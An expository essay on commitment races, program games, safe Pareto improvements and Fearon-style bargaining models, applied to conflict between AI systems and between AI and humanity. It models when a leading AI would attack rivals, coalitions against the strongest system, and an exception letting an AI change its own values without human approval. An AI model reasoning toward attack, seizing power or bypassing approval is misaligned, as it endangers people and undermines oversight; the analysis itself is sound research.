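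Once Ann has locked the wheel, Ben gets 2 if he notices and an average of 1.33 if he doesn't. But if Ann knew that he could not notice, she would have no reason to lock it, and he would average 2.67. Foresight therefore helps Ben respond to the commitment, but it also gives Ann a reason to make it. This harms Ben only if Ann knows he can notice, so a good predictor that can pass for a bad one avoids the harm. That may be difficult for a program whose code others can read.

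### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that agents may race to bind themselves, and that the race could end in disaster for all of them. He called these claims weakly held, but later added that they had stood the test of time. Writers on war use "commitment problem" for a different difficulty, in which a shift in power makes today's promises worthless.

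The argument is about "consequentialists", which here means agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent threatens anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. It also gives in to credible threats itself, unless it cares enough about its reputation. Kokotajlo's argument has three premises:

1. An agent that commits before the others gets more than it would by waiting.
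2. An agent does worse if it learns of the others' commitments before making its own.
3. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may lock in demands that cannot all be met, and then fight.

Whether an agent commits "before" another depends on which commitments it already knows about when it chooses, not on clock time, since each agent thinks and learns on its own timeline. An agent that commits after a minute's thought can therefore beat one that reasons for a year, works out what the first agent did, and adapts to it.

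Early commitment helps only if the other side believes it and would rather yield than fight. Among people, both conditions often fail. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but toddlers can't bind themselves to carry out such a threat, so her parents had reason to doubt it. A child who hands over lunch money can expect the bully to return the next day, so even a selfish child has a reason to refuse.

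*The Commitment Races problem* gives several reasons why AI systems might be different. A code change can give a program a lifelong commitment, others may be able to verify the change, and some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people are. Reputation may also matter less when a single threat can be devastating. These points show that the premise could hold for AI systems, but not that it will. If a single edit can create a commitment, another may be enough to remove it unless something prevents that.

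The premise about learning is stranger, because information can't normally hurt someone who is free to ignore it. Kokotajlo argues that a consequentialist isn't free to ignore it, because it adapts to every commitment it knows of. It would therefore rather commit before learning what others have committed to. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing or taking the larger part of a growing pot. Both do well if both keep passing, but each wants to take the larger part just before the other does. Similarly, all the agents would gain if everyone learned more before committing, but each is tempted to commit while it still knows little.

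Choosing not to predict another agent doesn't remove a commitment that agent has already made. It helps only if the other agent expects it and therefore doesn't commit, so the ignorance has to be visible. This may be harder for a highly capable agent than for a simple one, because the capable agent could probably predict the simple one with little effort and would have to show that it hadn't.

A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that none of this forces agents to hurry (ASI is artificial superintelligence). An agent can think about bargaining as long as it likes, provided it commits before it examines its particular counterpart and before its own reasoning becomes too computationally demanding for others to predict. This seems right but incomplete, and it weakens the case for rash commitments. However, careful thought about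 bargaining in general also reveals what a typical counterpart would do. The post's author soon became less sure that an agent could avoid accidentally forming an accurate picture of its counterpart.

Two agents may make incompatible commitments. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, described two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying a lock takes time, both may commit before either sees what the other has done.

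Agents can make conflicting commitments even when neither is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

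These can clash. Suppose two agents must divide 12 hours of computing time and get nothing if they fail to agree. Agent A values every hour at 1. Agent B values its first six hours at 2 each and has no use for more.

| | Hours for A, B | Payoffs to A, B | Product of payoffs | Share of own maximum (12 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 6, 6 | 6, 12 | 72 | 50%, 100% |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 8, 4 | 8, 8 | 64 | 67%, 67% |

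If A insists on the eight hours it would get under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and B insists on the six it would get under the Nash solution, their demands total 14 hours when only 12 are available. Each can cite a respectable theory under which the other is demanding more than its fair share.

An obvious objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the incentive to commit early makes them choose with less knowledge than they would otherwise have. That reply is only as strong as the first two premises, which depend on credibility and on how others respond. He claims only that the stakes justify more work on preventing disaster, not that disaster is the default outcome.

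### Programs that read each other's code

Agents that can inspect each other might be able to avoid the race. In a program game, which Moshe Tennenholtz analysed in a 2004 article, each player submits a program instead of a move. The program reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give a simple example that dates from 1984 and is due to Preston McAfee:

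*If the other program's code is the same as mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Call this program Match. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used above, it does as follows against two simpler programs:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Always defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Match** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Two copies of Match cooperate and get 3 each. A player that switches to "always defect" gets 1, because its code no longer matches. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, which it cannot be in the ordinary version of this one-round game. But two players who both submit "always defect" are also in equilibrium, because neither can get more than 1 if it alone changes its program.

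Equilibria can also be lopsided. Suppose one player submits a program that tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate, and the other submits a program that always cooperates with it. Each program defects against any program except the expected one. The first player averages 4 and the second 1.5. The second has no reason to switch, because it would get at most 1 with any other program.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe the general result, called a folk theorem. Under many kinds of commitment, players can reach in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each player at least its security level. Mutual transparency makes good agreements possible, but the players still have to settle on one.

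Agents can fail to reach an agreement even with perfect transparency. In an example by DiGiovanni and colleagues, two people have AI assistants that must agree on a time to meet. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both people get 0. Each person thinks the other will probably submit a program that holds out for its own favourite slot but gives way to a program that always insists. The best reply is a program that always insists, so both people submit one. Each program can read the other, but by then neither can change, so the assistants don't agree and both people get 0.

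### Policies that refuse to give way

Some researchers attribute the problem to how ordinary agents decide. An ordinary agent chooses the best action given what it has learned. An "updateless" agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything, even if doing so now leaves it worse off. It may refuse to swerve for a driver who has locked the steering wheel, because a known policy of refusing would have discouraged most drivers from locking it.

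Suppose such an agent is going to play Chicken against many drivers. A share *r* of them will drive straight whatever its policy is, and the rest predict its policy and choose their best response. If the agent always yields, everyone drives straight and it gets 2 from each game. If it always drives straight, it crashes into the share *r* and gets 0 from those games, while the rest swerve to avoid a crash and it gets 3 from each of theirs. Its average is then 3(1 − *r*), which is more than 2 only if *r* is below one third.

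So the agent needs a good estimate of *r* before it learns much about the drivers. If the estimate is wrong, an updateless agent keeps to the policy anyway. Two such agents with different starting beliefs can both refuse to yield and crash. Kokotajlo thinks becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so there is a race to become updateless too. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it.

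A milder policy is to make the demand conditional. Each of the AIs that want 60% could promise to drop its demand if it finds that the other has made an incompatible one. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI may prefer an unconditional demand because it expects others to exploit such a promise by demanding more.

An agent can also reject offers more often the greedier they are. Suppose A offers B four of the 12 hours of computing time, and B thinks that six would be fair. B can accept with a probability just under 3/4. A then expects slightly less than six hours, so it would have done better to offer the even split. They fail to agree about one time in four, instead of every time, as they would if B always refused such offers. B loses something too, because it expects about three hours when it could have had four by accepting. Yudkowsky proposed a procedure in 2013 for agents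 with different notions of fairness, but as *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes, he did not prove that each agent would prefer to take part.

The April 2025 post applies a similar rule to agents that commit without seeing each other. Each demands a share of a pie and destroys anything the other takes beyond what that demand leaves. It also destroys a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short. If both demand 51%, each ends up with a share *x* such that

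*x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*),

which makes *x* 47%. The extra penalty is there because someone who demands 70% would otherwise risk nothing: at worst they would be cut back to 49%, and they might meet someone who asks for only 30%.

The rule keeps losses small only when the disagreement is small. By the same arithmetic, two demands of 60% leave each side with 20%, and two demands of 67% destroy the whole pie. The post predicts that superintelligent agents will guess each other's demands well enough to avoid this.

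All these policies deter only agents that respond to them. A greedy agent can also adopt a mirror-image policy and punish anyone who holds out for an even split. If it expects most others to give way, it has as much reason to adopt this policy as a fair-minded agent has to resist. Fair policies have some advantages, since an even split is easier to coordinate on and bullies may provoke others to unite against them. Whether these advantages are large enough depends on which agents exist, which is an empirical question.

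### Making disagreement cheaper

Another approach reduces the harm a disagreement causes without resolving it. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that is certain to leave none of them worse off, even if nobody can predict how they would have bargained without it. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory might hold a lottery for it, giving each country the same chance of winning as it would have had in the war.

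Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain. Both countries arm, because an armed country could overrun an unarmed one, so two demands mean war. The payoffs are:

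| Armed countries | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Now the two countries give their representatives new instructions. Neither representative may raise an army, so if both make demands, there is no war and each country gets 1. But the representatives must treat that outcome as if it were worth −3, for instance because their pay depends on it. They face the same payoff table as before, so they should make the same choices. If those choices would have led to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, each gets what it would have got anyway.

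If *w* is the probability that both representatives demand the desert, each country gains 4*w* on average. In the symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, so *w* is 1/16 and a country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. If each demands it half the time, *w* is 1/4 and the average rises from 0 to 1. The countries don't have to know or agree on *w*. That is the advantage over agreeing not to demand the desert, which a country that expects to get 2 would reject.

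Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option if another is strictly better whatever the other side does, and play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country's instruction must also apply only if the other country gives a matching one. Otherwise one country could arm, seize the desert for a payoff of 5, and leave its unarmed rival with −5.

The most serious objection, I think, would be easy to miss in the table, so it helps to go back to the real payoffs.

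Without armies, a country that demands the desert gets 1 if the other also demands it and 2 if the other refrains. A country that refrains gets 0 if the other demands the desert and 1 if both refrain. Aliceland is therefore tempted to appoint a representative who always demands the desert. If Bobbesia's representative still demands it only a quarter of the time, Bobbesia averages 0.25, less than the 0.75 it had before the scheme existed.

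The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, in which insured people take more risks. It expects agents to join such a scheme only if joining does not encourage the other side to demand more, and it regards the exact condition as an open problem. Timing may matter, since a party that chooses its demands before learning of the scheme has no reason to inflate them.

Many safe Pareto improvements may be available, and the parties may disagree about which to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem with programs that renegotiate. Each program works out what would happen if both sides stuck to their original plans. If the result is wasteful, each program lists the better outcomes it would accept, and they choose one that appears on both lists. A program can adjust its list to the other program, so it need not offer a concession to a counterpart that would have settled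 for less.

Under their assumptions, each player is willing to list enough outcomes to guarantee everyone a minimum payoff. A player's minimum is the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome, meaning one that has no Pareto improvement. In the scheduling example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, and each person gets 1 from the slot they like less. The two insistent assistants would therefore end up in slot 3, where both people get 1 instead of 0.

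The guaranteed minimum is only what a player would get by conceding everything, so it protects against catastrophe but not against a very bad deal. The proof can't guarantee a higher minimum, because a player that offers its opponent more than the opponent would get by conceding everything gives that opponent a reason to hold out. The result also assumes that the players submit their programs simultaneously, can read each other's code perfectly, know each other's payoffs and believe that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and his co-authors worked, wants to relax several of these assumptions. One worry is that an agent that stays out of the scheme might bargain harder against those that join.

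Researchers have recently tried to make the method more widely usable. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies promises that others can check after the game has been played, which is less demanding for the players than reading code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add side payments. In one of their versions of Chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0.

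The drivers agree in advance what each result of a symbolic version of the game will lead to, then play it by writing "dare" or "swerve" on paper. If only the first driver writes "dare", the second concedes and receives a payment of 3, so they get 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 instead of −9. Every payoff *v* in the original game becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5, so the drivers have the same incentives as before and neither ever does worse on average. In randomly generated games, allowing payments made such improvements considerably more common. The payments must be enforceable, however, and rivals on the brink of a fight may have no way to enforce them.

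### Would a superintelligence find this easy?

The April 2025 post argues that no intelligent agent with real power can turn itself into a "rock with an ultimatum" convincingly enough for others to know about it before they commit themselves. It concludes that, since each agent must choose without knowing what the others will demand, each should choose a demand that is likely to be compatible with theirs, such as half. A commenter added that agents that consistently refuse a rock's terms make the earlier decision to become a rock less attractive.

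Within four days, the author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any rock that became one without being able to foresee the exception. The exception helps whenever the agent meets such a rock, and it can't encourage anyone to become one, because it excludes everyone it influenced. But if other agents reason the same way, those that become rocks without knowing they would benefit will do well, which restores the advantage of committing early and in ignorance.

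*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* argues that an AI could be capable enough to seize power without being good at avoiding failed negotiations. Even arbitrarily capable agents might make incompatible demands because they start from different beliefs or take different shortcuts in their reasoning. If so, closing the capability gap between two agents would not by itself make them safe from each other.

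The two sides are closer than the post's title suggests. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident. This position seems better supported than the more confident one, which requires nearly all powerful agents to arrive at compatible policies, and nobody has shown that they would. But the case for worry rests on thought experiments and on models in which commitments are perfectly credible.

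The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise thinks that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without prompting. It worries that AIs or their developers might mistakenly rule these improvements out before anyone has thought the matter through. It reports, though only anecdotally, that the models available in spring 2026 were mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given a lot of background material.

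One of its examples involves a surrogate goal, something harmless that an agent comes to care about so that others will threaten that instead of what it originally valued. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human. Developers would have to word the exception narrowly, because it would let an AI change its own values when nobody could object.

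## Why agents that could agree may still fight, and what coexistence requires

Incompatible commitments are only one reason why two agents might fight when a deal would have suited both of them better. Political scientists have studied this problem between states for decades. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys lives and resources, so whatever the outcome, both sides would have done better to agree to it without fighting. An explanation of a war between rational states therefore has to show what stopped them from making a deal, as well as that each expected to gain from fighting.

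### The deals that beat fighting

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the fighting does *c*_A of damage to A and *c*_B to B. War is worth *p* − *c*_A to A on average, and 1 − *p* − *c*_B to B. A prefers peace if its share is above *p* − *c*_A, and B prefers peace if A's share is below *p* + *c*_B. Both prefer any split between these limits to war.

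If *p*, A's chance of winning, is 0.5 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.4 to each, and both do better with any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. If A is much stronger and would win nine times out of ten, the deals that beat fighting give A between 0.8 and 1. The range is as wide as before, because its width is the sum of the two losses, but B can get at most 0.2. In this model, inequality affects who gets what, but doesn't by itself cause war.

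The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the thing in dispute is divisible. Fearon thinks few disputes are truly indivisible, because the parties can add side payments or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. But in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), Clifton gives the example of two countries that draw lots for a holy site. After the draw, the loser has no reason to give up the site unless something binds it to do so. Powell (2006) likewise finds that even when the prize is indivisible, there are agreements both sides would prefer to fighting, and that bargaining fails because the sides can't commit to them.

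Keeping the peace can also take a lot of resources, which *The Causes of War*, a set of university lecture notes, lists as a separate cause of rational war. If A and B each had to spend 0.15 on weapons and guards to keep the peace, each would lose more than in a war that took 0.1 from each of them.

### What the two sides hide from each other

A deal can exist without the parties finding it. Suppose A makes a single demand, which B must either accept or fight over. Each side is still equally likely to win, and A would still lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, but A doesn't know how much B would lose. A tough B would lose 0.1 and so accept any demand up to 0.6. A reluctant B would lose 0.3 and accept any demand up to 0.8.

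If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is reluctant to fight, it can demand 0.6 and be sure of getting it, or demand 0.8 and risk a war. The larger demand has a 70% chance of getting A 0.8 and a 30% chance of starting a war worth 0.4 to A, for an average of 0.68. Since this is more than 0.6, A does better by demanding 0.8 and accepting a 30% chance of war. Neither agent has made a mistake, even though A knows that demanding 0.6 would avoid the risk.

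B can't solve this by telling A that it is tough, because a reluctant B would say the same thing. Fearon proves that in a game of this kind, as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random, announcements that carry no penalty for B change neither the demand nor the risk of war. An announcement is more believable if B has something to lose by making it. But the most convincing signals, such as mobilising troops, are often convincing because they make war more likely, which a reluctant state would want to avoid.

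The two sides may also disagree about who would win. If each puts its own chance at 80%, and so values war at 0.7, no division of a prize worth 1 can give both sides that much. Fearon argues that perfectly rational parties can disagree about their chances only if they have different information. But he also allows for parties that differ in their ability to handle complexity, and suspects that this may matter more in practice than secret information does. Rational leaders should sometimes conclude from an adversary's refusal to back down that it is stronger than they thought, but Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis.

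The side with the better estimate may not be able to use it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had a far better intelligence service and knew how much its army had improved. Most historians think it would have accepted a compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it. A highly capable AI system facing a less capable opponent could easily be in Japan's position.

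### When one side is about to grow stronger

Parties that hide nothing from each other can still fail to reach a deal if the balance of power is about to change. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1 in every period, and a payoff one period later is worth δ times as much as it is now. A would win a war with probability *p*₁ today and with a higher probability, *p*₂, from the next period on. The winner keeps the whole prize forever. In each period A makes a demand, and B either accepts it or fights, which reduces B's payoff once by *c*_B.

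Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B will put up with, which is *p*₂ + *c*_B(1 − δ) in every period. B can see this coming. The most A can offer today is the whole of today's prize, and Fearon shows that B will attack anyway if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*_B(1 − δ)².

Suppose δ = 0.9, *p*₁ = 0.5, *p*₂ = 0.8, and war costs each side 1. All the prizes from now on are worth 10 in total, so the cost of war is a tenth of what is at stake, as in the first example. If B fights today, it gets half of 10, minus 1, which is 4. If B waits, it gets 1 today. From then on A demands 0.9 per period and leaves B 0.1, which is worth another 0.9 to B today. Waiting is therefore worth 1.9, which is less than 4, so B attacks. In the formula, 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22, which is well above 0.01.

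A also loses from this, since war is worth 4 to A and a permanent even split would be worth 5 to each. But A can't bind itself to keep accepting an even split once it is strong enough to get nine tenths. B attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, not because it fears that A will attack.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning still rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but in five steps of 0.06. The same condition applies to each step, and δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ is never more than 0.004, so there is no war. In the first period A has to leave B 94% of the prize, but A keeps more as it grows stronger. B ends up with 4 in total, the same as it would have got by fighting, and A keeps everything the two save by not fighting. Powell argues that large, rapid shifts of power are common to several kinds of bargaining failure that Fearon treated separately.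 A state that expects an AI project to give its rival a sudden lead has this kind of reason to sabotage the project early.

One of those other failures comes from the advantage of striking first. Suppose each side would win 65% of the time if it struck first and 35% if the other did, and that fighting would lose each side a tenth of the value at stake. Each then needs at least 55% of that value to give up the chance of striking first, and they can't both have it. In general, no peaceful division holds if the gain in the odds from going first exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than duel but would each like best to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game doesn't help, because a player who is shot can't play again. Fearon doubts, though, that first-strike advantages have often been enough to cause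 a war by themselves. The European leaders of July 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had been living at peace with the same weapons for years. More plausibly, first-strike advantages leave fewer deals that both sides would accept, which makes secrecy and mistrust more likely to lead to war.

### Whether greater capability removes the causes

If sufficiently capable AI systems would avoid wasteful fights without help, there would be less need for research on preventing those fights. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) therefore treats whether they would as one of the main questions, and Clifton's part of the series argues that capability may not be enough. Whether capability is enough depends on the cause of the fight. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model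 to conflict between humans and AI systems with roughly human-level power.

Greater capability could make secrecy much less of an obstacle to agreement. An AI system might let its counterpart inspect a copy of it, to see how bad it would really find a conflict. If full disclosure would also reveal a weakness, the two systems could have copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what is needed for a bargain. Or one system could disclose everything on condition that the other first commits not to exploit what it learns. Clifton says that agents that can make such conditional disclosures and commitments always have an efficient equilibrium available.

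But someone has to be able to check what is disclosed. The only way to determine a very complex system's willingness to fight might be to run simulations of it that take a lot of computation. The problem is probably worse between unequal agents, since a weaker inspector may be unable to tell an honest copy from a doctored one. Goldstein expects many such problems between humans and AI systems, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are difficult to interpret, and they may analyse the same evidence quite differently from us. He recommends better measurement and AI systems that process information more as people do.

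The same goes for commitment. Two capable systems could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton worries that an early system may be able to start a destructive war well before it can design a trustworthy successor, or that it may be able to design one but afraid of falling behind a rival while doing so. Humans who bargain with an AI system can't rebuild themselves in this way.

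Capability helps least with the problem of shifting power, because rising capability causes the shift. Goldstein expects AI systems to gain abilities in sudden jumps, and perhaps to improve themselves, which would produce the large, fast changes that break bargains. He proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities. In the worked example, the AI system, A, would welcome a cap that it couldn't evade, because it is better off rising by 0.06 at a time than provoking an attack by rising all at once.

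Greater capability also does not reliably prevent agents from making clashing commitments. Systems that can bind themselves more firmly can make both peace treaties and threats more credible, and Clifton thinks a small improvement in this ability might lead to more threats and greater losses overall. Goldstein is concerned about how the two sides in a war would coordinate to limit it. Human armies have sometimes done so by respecting obvious lines, such as borders or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An AI system may have no cities, civilians or territory, so it is unclear what the two sides would agree to spare. He suggests giving AI systems some physical territory so that there is such a line.

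Clifton also considers agents that don't mind conflict. An agent might want to harm its rival for its own sake, or prefer endless punishment to a settlement it considers unfair. Greater capability doesn't prevent this, because fighting isn't a mistake given what the agent wants. Such extreme preferences are unlikely, but milder versions would shrink the range of acceptable deals. Training could encourage these preferences if it rewards systems for ranking above their opponents, since lowering an opponent's score then counts as much as raising one's own.

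*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that powerful agents with clashing goals mostly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference, and supports this with examples from the natural world. These examples are useful evidence that war is not inevitable. But the relative power of two animal species usually changes slowly, and Fearon's model also predicts peace in that case.

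Goldstein sets aside cases where the gap is extreme, saying that models of strategic conflict don't apply to them, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills. The formula shows why, since the most the weaker side can get in a deal is 1 − *p* + *c*_A, its chance of winning plus the damage it can do to the stronger side. If it would win one time in a hundred and could do damage worth 0.001, it can get no more than 0.011.

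### Coalitions against the strongest

Weaker parties can also combine, and this can cancel a lead completely. Suppose three parties have weights of 5, 3 and 3, and it takes a combined weight of 6 to impose a decision. The weights might stand for votes, or roughly for computing power or military strength. The strongest party holds 45% of the total, but it can't win alone. Any two parties can win together, including the two weaker ones, so the strongest needs a partner as much as the others do.

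The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, is based on how often each party brings the total up to 6 when the parties join a coalition one at a time, in every possible order. The second party to join always does this. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a third of the power.

The strongest party gained no power by growing from 3 to 5, because all three parties would also have equal power at 3, 3 and 3. But suppose it keeps growing and a decision still requires more than half of the total weight. At 6, the other two can no longer win without it. At 7, it can impose any decision alone, and the others have no power. This is an extreme version of the sudden shift that leads to preventive war, and it gives the two weaker parties a strong reason to act while the leader is still at 5.

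Weaker agents may not manage to hold a coalition together against a stronger one. Suppose there are 12 units to divide, and the weaker parties, B and C, plan to take 6 each. The strongest, A, can offer B 7 units to change sides and keep 5 for itself instead of getting nothing. C can then make A or B a better offer. No division is stable, because two parties can always do better by dropping the third. If the parties can bargain forever, A's greater strength doesn't help it.

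It does help if the first deal is irreversible. If A and B eliminate C, A has a weight of 5 against B's 3 and no longer needs to honour its promise of 7 units. If the survivors divide the 12 units in proportion to their weights, B gets 4.5. A far-sighted B would choose 6 with C over 4.5 with A, but only if it trusts C to turn down the same offer.

| B's payoff | C stays loyal | C is willing to sell out |
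|---|---|---|
| **B stays loyal** | 6 | 0 |
| **B is willing to sell out** | 4.5 | 2.25 |

The 2.25 figure is based on A picking one at random if B and C are both willing to sell out. B should stay loyal only if it thinks the chance of C selling out is below 40%. So A can succeed without offering generous terms if it makes B and C suspicious enough of each other, and a more capable agent may well be good at that.

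Larger groups also face a free-rider problem. If A's weight is still 5 and ten other parties have a weight of 1 each, six of them must act together to outweigh A, and each would rather leave the risk to the others. The weaker parties may also notice the danger too late, or be unable to talk without A listening. The arithmetic shows only that AI agents could form such coalitions, and multi-party experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

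### One superintelligence or several

In the draft paper *The polarity problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether, if superintelligences exist, there is more likely to be one or several. They tentatively conclude that several would be safer for humanity. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 90% chance that it doesn't share them, but if many survive, about a tenth of them should. Humans might also find a place in a coalition of systems that don't care about them, much as small states have influence in alliances.

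The argument depends heavily on the systems being independent. With 20 independent systems, the chance that at least one shares human values is 88%, but if they were all built by similar methods and share the same flaw, 20 are no safer than one. Even if a tenth of the systems do share human values, that might not be enough. In the voting example, a party has power only because others need it to win, and the other nine tenths of the systems may not need that tenth.

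Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein stress a different danger, that humans could become casualties of wars between AI systems. They concede that if such wars are likely to be frequent, taking the one-time gamble on a single system might be safer.

The rest of the draft models how a single winner might emerge. A leader and a follower each go through a "takeoff", after which they can act on the world. The follower begins later by a lag time, LT. Planning and carrying out an attack takes the leader an attack time, AT, and preparing a defence takes the follower a defence time, DT. An attack permanently disables a rival that has no defence ready and fails against one that has. The leader therefore wins outright if

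AT < LT + DT.

The length of the takeoff cancels out because the leader and the follower both go through it. The follower is safe only if it can prepare a defence faster than the leader can prepare an attack, by a margin large enough to make up for its late start.

The draft gives an example in which attack takes 100 days, defence takes 50, and the follower starts 51 days after the leader. The leader wins by one day. If a shortage of resources made both attack and defence take 50% longer, attack would take 150 days, but the follower's defence would be ready on day 126. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend limiting AI systems' access to resources. This works only if defence is already faster than attack. If it is slower, the leader wins however much both slow down. Drawing on research about computer security, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attack may well be faster, at least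 when neither side has invested much, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed.

In later versions the systems choose whether to attack. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, not attacking at 40, and a failed attack at 20. It attacks if its chance of success is above 25%. If heavy retaliation would lower the value of a failed attack to −100, that chance must be above 70%. Having more rivals also makes attack less attractive. A leader with an independent 90% chance of beating each of ten rivals has only a 35% chance of beating them all. A system that isn't sure it is in the lead has further reason to defend, because another system may attack while it prepares its own attack.

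The draft recommends giving each system less information about its rivals' capabilities, so that none can be confident of a successful attack. This conflicts with Fearon's model, in which uncertainty about the other side is a main cause of war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are aware of this, and explain that information prevents wars by helping the parties find a bargain, which their own model rules out. They defend that assumption by arguing that a follower gains nothing from making concessions if the leader will still benefit from attacking afterwards. That is reasonable when an attack is certain to succeed and would do the attacker little harm, since a side that can neither win nor do any damage has nothing to bargain with. When the outcome is in doubt, bargaining becomes possible and secrecy looks much less wise.

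Having more AI projects would shorten the lag between them, but the draft acknowledges that it would also make it harder for humanity to decide not to build such systems at all, or to catch and disable a dangerous one. According to the draft, the policy may not make humans safer on balance.

### Rights, trade and a widening gap

If several powerful agents coexist, they need a reason to keep the peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein look for one in private law. They begin with a one-round game in which humanity and an AI system with conflicting goals can each attack or ignore the other. Their illustrative payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma used above, multiplied by a thousand, so attacking is better for each side whatever the other does.

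They propose giving AI systems enforceable rights to own property and make contracts. Suppose an AI system offers a year of medical research in return for computing time. Without a court to enforce the deal, whoever delivers first may get nothing back, so the trade doesn't happen. If contracts are enforceable, both sides profit and can keep trading as long as neither attacks. The proposal doesn't require AI systems to care about people, so it appeals to anyone who doubts that we will learn to build systems that do.

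Let *V* be the value to each side of lasting peace, including all future trade. As before, a side gets 5 if it attacks a peaceful counterpart, 1 if both attack, and 0 if only the other attacks. If *V* is above 5, each side does best to stay peaceful when the other does. It still does best to attack if the other attacks, so peace also requires some trust. A side should stay peaceful if it thinks the chance that the other will is above 1/(*V* − 4). This threshold is one half if *V* is 6 and one fifth if *V* is 9, so peace requires less trust when the gains from trade are larger.

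One criticism is that "humanity" doesn't act as one. An AI system will deal with particular companies and governments, and some of them may want to break a bargain that others want to keep. Property rights can also change the balance of power that the bargain rests on, because an AI system can spend what it earns on more computing hardware. Fearon describes a similar problem in 1939, when Finland refused to give some small islands to the Soviet Union. The islands mattered little, but the Finns believed Stalin would use them to press for more. Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems territory raises the same concern.

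The most important objection is that the bargain may fail as the gap in capability grows. Salib and Goldstein's model is about moderately powerful systems, which humans still have some chance of defeating. If the prize is again worth 1, the law guarantees humans half of it, and war costs the AI system 0.1, the system will respect the law as long as its chance of winning a war is below 0.6. If trade with humans is worth another 0.1 to the system, and war would end that trade, the limit rises to 0.7. But if the system keeps improving, its chance of winning will pass that limit too.

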